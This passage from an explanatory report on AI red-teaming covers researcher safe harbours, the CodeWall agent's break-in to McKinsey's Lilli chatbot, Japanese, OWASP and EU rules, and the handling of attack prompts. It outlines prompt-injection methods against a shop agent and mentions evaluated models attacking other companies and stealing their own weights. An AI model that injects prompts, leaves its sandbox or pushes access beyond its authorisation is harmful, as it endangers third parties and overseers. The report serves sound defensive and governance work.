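| Other people's data | Only what is needed to prove the flaw; no copying out or deletion | Tests must avoid harm to individuals, the public and IBM | Depends on the adopting company's guidelines |
| Disclosure | Not without notice; Anthropic asks to coordinate the timing | Findings must mainly promote security or safety | Responsible disclosure to the company |

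HackerOne's AI framework best serves someone who wants to publish a jailbreak, but only if the company concerned has adopted it. The framework also comes closer to settling who judges good faith. HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research, which companies can adopt alongside it, refers disputes to common best practice. The announcement of the AI framework includes no promise to keep researchers' accounts open, so the framework offers less than the technical safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

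The large AI developers keep closer control over who tests their systems. OpenAI invites good-faith vulnerability research and runs a bug bounty, but it also selects its own network of red-teamers. According to CyberScoop, it commissions their work and can decide which researchers get it, and some members spend as little as five to ten hours a year on it.

Authorisation that covers only a company's own systems leaves a serious gap for agents. If the shop adopted HackerOne's framework, it could authorise attacks on its system prompt, notes and refund rules. It could not authorise attacks on the systems of its model, mail and payment providers, and an email to the agent may reach all of them. BCG, a consulting firm with its own disclosure programme, explicitly excludes third parties' systems and data from its safe harbour. A careful researcher would have to check every outside service behind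 an agent, but she usually cannot identify those services.

### Would a safe harbour protect abusers?

Developers write restrictive terms mainly to deter abuse. A person who wants malicious code and one who wants to warn the developer that the system will produce it may send the same jailbreak, and either can claim to be a researcher.

A rough calculation shows how hard it is to rely on users' claims to be researchers. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for jailbreak attempts in a month, and 100 of them belong to researchers. If the company offers to leave researchers alone and 5% of the other 9,900 users falsely claim to be researchers, it receives 495 false claims and 100 true ones, so about five in six are false.

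Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what the person did. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it, so abusers would gain nothing. This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court can examine the evidence before it decides. It is less convincing for accounts, because a criminal who has already obtained working malicious code keeps it, whatever an appeals panel decides a month later.

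Advance approval would help because the company would know who the 100 researchers were before they started and could ignore late claims. But it would shut out people without institutional backing, like the artist who tested Midjourney, and they would still need a way to appeal. The risk of abuse therefore justifies refusing blanket immunity from bans, though it's a poor reason for a company to keep the right to sue researchers who followed its rules.

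### How researchers limit harm

A safe harbour protects the researcher but not a customer whose address she obtains. The safest option is to stay off live systems. *Conartist* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents that operate computers, used real operating systems and cloud services but confined every attack to dedicated test instances. Someone who wants to know whether this particular shop leaks addresses doesn't have that option.

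She can start with two accounts of her own and use the first to try to get the second's order, as the shop's testers do with staff accounts. Unlike them, she can't restrict which records the agent opens, so she should always give the exact order number. She should also leave the agent's shared notes alone, because she has no way to clean them. If a product keeps separate memories for each user, she could safely try to plant one in her own account.

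If the attack needs a web page, the tester should make sure the payload works only for her. She can put it at an address that nobody would guess, have the server show it only to requests that include a secret code, and mention only her own order number in the text. A stranger's agent is then unlikely to find the payload, and would probably not be affected if it did.

She should also stop once she has first proved that the flaw exists. Under the rules that Longpre and colleagues propose, a researcher who finds other people's data stops testing, reports the flaw immediately and deletes every copy. Microsoft's bounty rules, as quoted by the tracking site diostatus, forbid accessing, changing or taking customer data. An outsider who follows such rules can't measure an attack success rate, but the shop can measure it in its clone.

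Finally, she reports the flaw privately and gives the owner time to fix it. Longpre and colleagues describe 90 days as usual, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* gives 45 to 90 days as an example. These periods suit ordinary software, which the owner can usually repair. A model's developer may only be able to make a prompt injection less likely to succeed, so the payload could still work after the deadline, perhaps also against other companies that use the same model. Longpre and colleagues found no agreement among researchers on whether to publish the prompts themselves. A sensible compromise is to publish the weakness and its consequences on time but withhold the exact wording while it still works.

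### CodeWall and McKinsey's chatbot

A 2026 case shows how differently people can interpret these norms. On 28 February, an autonomous agent from the security start-up CodeWall broke into Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* claims that the agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours. It had found 22 entry points that required no login, one of them vulnerable to SQL injection. The agent used conventional hacking, without any adversarial prompt. But the database also contained Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have changed how the chatbot answered more than 43,000 employees.

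The two companies describe the extent of the access differently. CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files as accessible. McKinsey told The Stack that it had fixed the flaw within hours. It also said that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person accessed client data. SmarterX's *An AI Agent Broke Into McKinsey's Internal Platform in Under Two Hours* cites a Financial Times report in which a source close to McKinsey said the agent had reached only the files' names. Security analyst Edward Kiledjian points out in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026) that both companies could be right, because data can be accessible without anyone reading it. McKinsey's denial also covers only client data, while the records that CodeWall most clearly describes reading belonged to employees.

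CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that his company had followed McKinsey's disclosure policy, which "in our view" amounted to explicit authorisation. Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) describes the hack as part of McKinsey's HackerOne programme, which invites outsiders to test designated systems. Kiledjian objects that neither CodeWall nor independent reporting confirmed that Lilli was one of those systems. If it wasn't, the policy did not authorise the test, however well McKinsey responded. Price also says that CodeWall requested safe harbour when it reported the flaw, but a tester who is unsure of being covered should ask before attacking.

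CodeWall calls its testing "verification-only", meaning it did only what was needed to confirm each flaw and determine its scope and impact. Under Longpre and colleagues' stricter rule, the agent should have stopped when the first real employee identifier appeared. Instead, it went on to determine how much data was exposed and used a second flaw to read individual employees' search histories. Determining a flaw's scope can justify almost any amount of access. CodeWall also boasts that no human was involved during the attack, so nobody was there to decide that one record was enough. CodeWall did show restraint with the system prompts, describing changes to them only as something an attacker could have made.

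CodeWall did better at giving notice. It emailed McKinsey the next day, McKinsey closed the open entry points on 2 March, and CodeWall published on 9 March. Kiledjian considers nine days too short for a full investigation, but Price says that McKinsey checked and amended the post and agreed to the date. If so, the short interval is a weak objection, because waiting periods exist mainly to protect the owner and its users.

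Kiledjian is also troubled that an AI system chose the target. The Stack reports that Price had asked a model to suggest high-profile organisations with public disclosure policies, so a person set the criteria. Price could also have limited the attack by using a program outside the agent to end the run at the first real employee record. He would have needed only that record to show McKinsey that its database was open.

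## What rules do developers and regulators set for red-teaming?

A red team that the shop employs or hires doesn't need a safe harbour, because the owner has already authorised its attacks. It still needs rules on who approves a test, where the test runs and what happens to the material it produces. Most published rules on these points are voluntary. The legal duties fall mainly on developers of very large models and on anyone who handles personal data.

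### The Japanese guide's fifteen steps

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide divides a red-teaming exercise into fifteen steps in three phases. Two people do most of the work. The system manager (the "development and provision manager" in the guide) is responsible for the AI system under test. The lead attacker (the "attack planner/conductor") designs and carries out the attacks, and must be independent of the system manager.

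| Phase | Step | Who decides or acts |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1. Decide to launch a red team | Management, on a proposal from the system manager or the security or IT department |
| | 2. Allocate the budget and hire outsiders if necessary | System manager |
| | 3. Plan the scope and schedule | Red team, after consulting those affected |
| | 4. Prepare the test environment | Red team and system manager |
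| | 5. Agree whom to alert if something goes wrong | Red team |
| Attack | 6. Identify the risks | Lead attacker, with the system manager, subject experts and risk staff |
| | 7. Design the attacks | Lead attacker |
| | 8. Carry them out | Lead attacker |
| | 9. Keep records | Lead attacker |
| | 10. Announce the end and ask colleagues to restore the defences | Lead attacker |
| Reporting and repair | 11. Analyse the results | Lead attacker |
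| | 12. Report the findings and ask colleagues to check the facts | Lead attacker |
| | 13. Write the final report, including the effect on the business | System manager |
| | 14. Plan and carry out repairs | System manager, with management's approval |
| | 15. Follow up, and test again if necessary | Management reviews progress |

Step 8 has three stages. The lead attacker first tries known attacks on the model, often with an automated tool. Such tools report many false successes, so an expert checks them by hand. The attacker then adapts the attacks that work to the target, starting from the intended harm. For the shop, the harm is a refund, so the attacker works out which tool call the model would have to make and writes an email to trigger it. Finally, the attacker tries the email on the whole system.

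Before step 8 of the institute's process, somebody has to confirm that an attack raises no ethical, legal or social problems, but the institute doesn't specify who. In the shop this should be the owner, because otherwise the lead attacker would be judging their own plan. The system manager also has a conflict of interest, because they control the red team's budget and write the final report on their own system. The shop can reduce this problem by also sending the lead attacker's report directly to the owner.

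The company dissolves the red team at the end of step 14, although step 15 may require another test. Whoever runs that test will need the original records.

### Where to test, and with whose data

Three other organisations publish comparable advice. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the model, the software around it, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour in use. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from the US non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, focuses on AI agents. An independent online summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, outlines the guide's method. NIST discusses red-teaming in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a voluntary guide to managing the risks of generative AI.

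| Guidance | Where to test | Users and data |
|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | If live testing is difficult, "consider conducting it in a staging or development environment" | Notify organisations that an attack may affect; protect the records |
| OWASP | Environments that "closely mimic real-world deployment scenarios" | "Avoid using real user data without proper consent and anonymization" |
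| Cloud Security Alliance | "Protected/isolated testing environments", according to the summary | Check that the agent's logs don't leak personal, card or health data |
| NIST | Often a "controlled environment", before or after release | No detailed procedure for data that a red team exposes |

OWASP is mainly concerned with making the test environment realistic. A clone with a working connection to the shop's mail server would meet its description of a good test environment but could still email customers. OWASP's rules of engagement include headings for data handling and rollback (returning a system to its earlier state), but the team must decide what to write under them. OWASP also recommends attacks that exhaust a system's resources or run up its owner's bill but, unlike the Japanese guide, doesn't limit where testers may try them.

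OWASP's rule on real user data requires both consent and anonymisation. To follow it in shadow mode, the shop would need customers' permission to use their emails and would also have to remove any details that identify them. Removing those details would take away some of the realism that makes shadow mode useful.

The Cloud Security Alliance's advice to isolate the environment matters because, in one of its tests, the team uses a compromised agent's credentials to try to enter connected systems. If the connections were real and the systems belonged to someone else, the test would be a break-in. The check on logs needs data that looks personal, which the team can invent.

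Teams that need detailed rules on handling data have to turn to older security guidance. The Japan AI Safety Institute refers readers to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), which covers how testers should collect, store, transmit and destroy data. NIST wrote it long before companies deployed language models, but a leaked address needs the same protection whether testers obtained it from an agent or a badly configured server.

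Neither the Japanese guide nor the OWASP guide tells the team to check that its test environment is sealed. Both date from early 2025, before the intrusions of 2026 led Anthropic to require its outside evaluators to make such checks.

### What does the EU AI Act require?

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Such models are so capable and widely used that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Providers must also reduce the risks they find, protect the model with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents.

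The developer of the shop's model may therefore have to test it, but the shop has no such duty for its agent. A contract can require smaller companies to test. OWASP gives the example of Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, which promises to defend customers against copyright claims and requires start-ups to carry out red-teaming.

Article 55 does not specify where the tests should run. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it must consider how giving evaluators access could endanger the model's security and take suitable precautions. The code's other security measures mainly protect a model's weights from theft, including theft by the model itself.

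These measures may lead a developer to use a sandbox, but the code doesn't set out how to seal a test environment so that the model can't harm outsiders. In Anthropic's incidents, the models attacked other companies while their weights stayed where they were, so a developer could protect its weights well and still allow such attacks.

### Who may keep attack prompts and dangerous outputs?

Developers need the successful attack prompts to repair a system, but attackers need them too. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants red teams to record their attacks so that someone can repeat them after the repair. For manual tests, it suggests using a proxy, a program that copies every prompt on its way to the system. The red team's report then contains the exact prompts and responses from successful attacks.

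The institute tells companies to keep these records for a set period, under their own confidentiality rules, and to guard the report because attackers could use it. It doesn't suggest how long the period should be or who may read the prompts. OWASP advises teams to build harder test sets from the prompts that succeed, which is a reason to keep them for a long time. The shop could reasonably let the developers who maintain its tests keep the prompts and give everyone else a description without the exact wording.

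An outside testing firm will probably want to reuse successful prompts with other clients. The shop loses little if the firm keeps a general technique such as role-play, which attackers already know. But a prompt that the firm wrote to get past this shop's filter reveals how the filter works, so the contract should require the firm to delete it or hand it over.

Some outputs are dangerous in themselves, such as working malware or instructions for making a poison. The Japan AI Safety Institute's general advice to take screenshots of successful attacks suits these outputs poorly, because a screenshot preserves the dangerous text. The team can instead record the prompt's ID, an expert's rating and a short description. If someone has to check the rating later, the team can encrypt the full output, give only named people access and set a date for deleting it.

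Automated red-teaming can produce another hazardous by-product, the attacker model itself. OWASP recommends using "uncensored" models as attackers and suggests training them on questions paired with harmful answers. Such a model may help anyone who obtains it to do harm. OWASP's advice doesn't cover who may keep the model or how to store it.

### Personal data in the records

When a test exposes a real customer's address, the team needs evidence of the leak but has little reason to keep the address. OWASP recommends that companies keep immutable logs of all prompts. Because nobody can alter these logs afterwards, attackers can't use them to cover their tracks, but the company can't remove the address either.

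Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only as long as the purpose for holding it requires. The shop can reconcile this rule with secure, permanent logging by storing customers' details in a separate file that the team can delete. The log would hold the time, the attack's ID and a random reference number. In the report, the team can black out the address and state that a second person confirmed it was real.

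If the leak counts as a personal data breach, the shop must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the shop must also tell the customer. The team should therefore include the person who decides whether to notify them in the contact list it agrees in step 5, especially if it tests at weekends.

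The GDPR also requires the shop to have a data-processing contract with any outside firm that handles customers' data on its behalf. The confidentiality agreement that the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends doesn't replace that contract.

### Protecting the testers

Someone who tests a model for harmful output may have to read a lot of it. OWASP's checklists cover hate speech, extremist content and controls against child sexual abuse material, but OWASP offers no advice on protecting testers. The Japanese guide doesn't cover the subject either.

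Majumdar and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, warn that harmful content and having to think like an attacker can both affect testers' mental health and make them less productive. They don't estimate how often this happens. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic surveyed people they had paid to attack language models. The participants generally enjoyed the task and reported few strong negative emotions. But the researchers had warned them about the content and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate, so the survey is weak evidence about people who do this work full-time for months or who have to look at images.

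Employers in the EU have a general duty to protect their workers' health, including mental health. This duty may not cover freelance testers, so a company that hires them should put the same protection in their contracts.

Automation can reduce the amount of disturbing material people read, but automated tools misjudge some results, so somebody still has to check them, as OWASP warns. The shop could have a program grade the outputs first, then show testers only the uncertain cases and a small sample of the rest. It should also let testers refuse a topic without giving a reason. Most of the shop's tests involve refunds and addresses, so these precautions matter mainly when testers try to make the agent abuse customers.

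### Is red-teaming sometimes done for show?

Majumdar and colleagues report that AI red-teaming has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for judging results, which has led to concerns that companies sometimes do it for show. They want companies to track the problems they find, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new ones. They call red-teaming without this follow-up "merely a performative exercise". A company doesn't have to fix every problem, in their view, but it should know which risks it is accepting.

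The last two steps of the Japanese process address this criticism, since management has to approve a repair plan and then review its progress. OWASP also recommends testing again after repairs. But both sets of advice are voluntary, and a company that tests for show can stop after the report. Article 55 is binding and requires providers to reduce risks as well as test for them, but it covers few companies. The Code of Practice adds some outside scrutiny because it normally requires independent evaluators.

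The guides leave the scope of red-teaming less settled. The Japan AI Safety Institute requires teams to consider seven topics, including toxic output, fairness, privacy and security, and to test the whole system, which addresses the complaint that red teams look only at models. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start earlier and ask whether a problem needs AI at all. The institute recommends analysing risks from the planning stage, but to secure the system rather than to question whether anyone should build it. For the shop, asking whether refunds need AI could matter more than any test, because if only employees could issue refunds, the late-parcel email would have to fool a person to get one.

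The criteria for success are also unsettled. OWASP gives the example of flagging a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts, but a team that always stopped at 15 would miss an attack with a 5% success rate per attempt about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). OWASP plans to add guidance on thresholds. Some of the measures it already suggests, such as the number of tests completed each week and the total amount of text processed, track activity, so a team could improve both without fixing any of the weaknesses it found.

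OWASP also suggests measuring how well repairs work, which is much more useful if the team repeats the attack enough times. Suppose the late-parcel email succeeded on 20% of attempts before the repair. If it then fails 14 times in a row, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen, but the new rate could still be as high as 19%.
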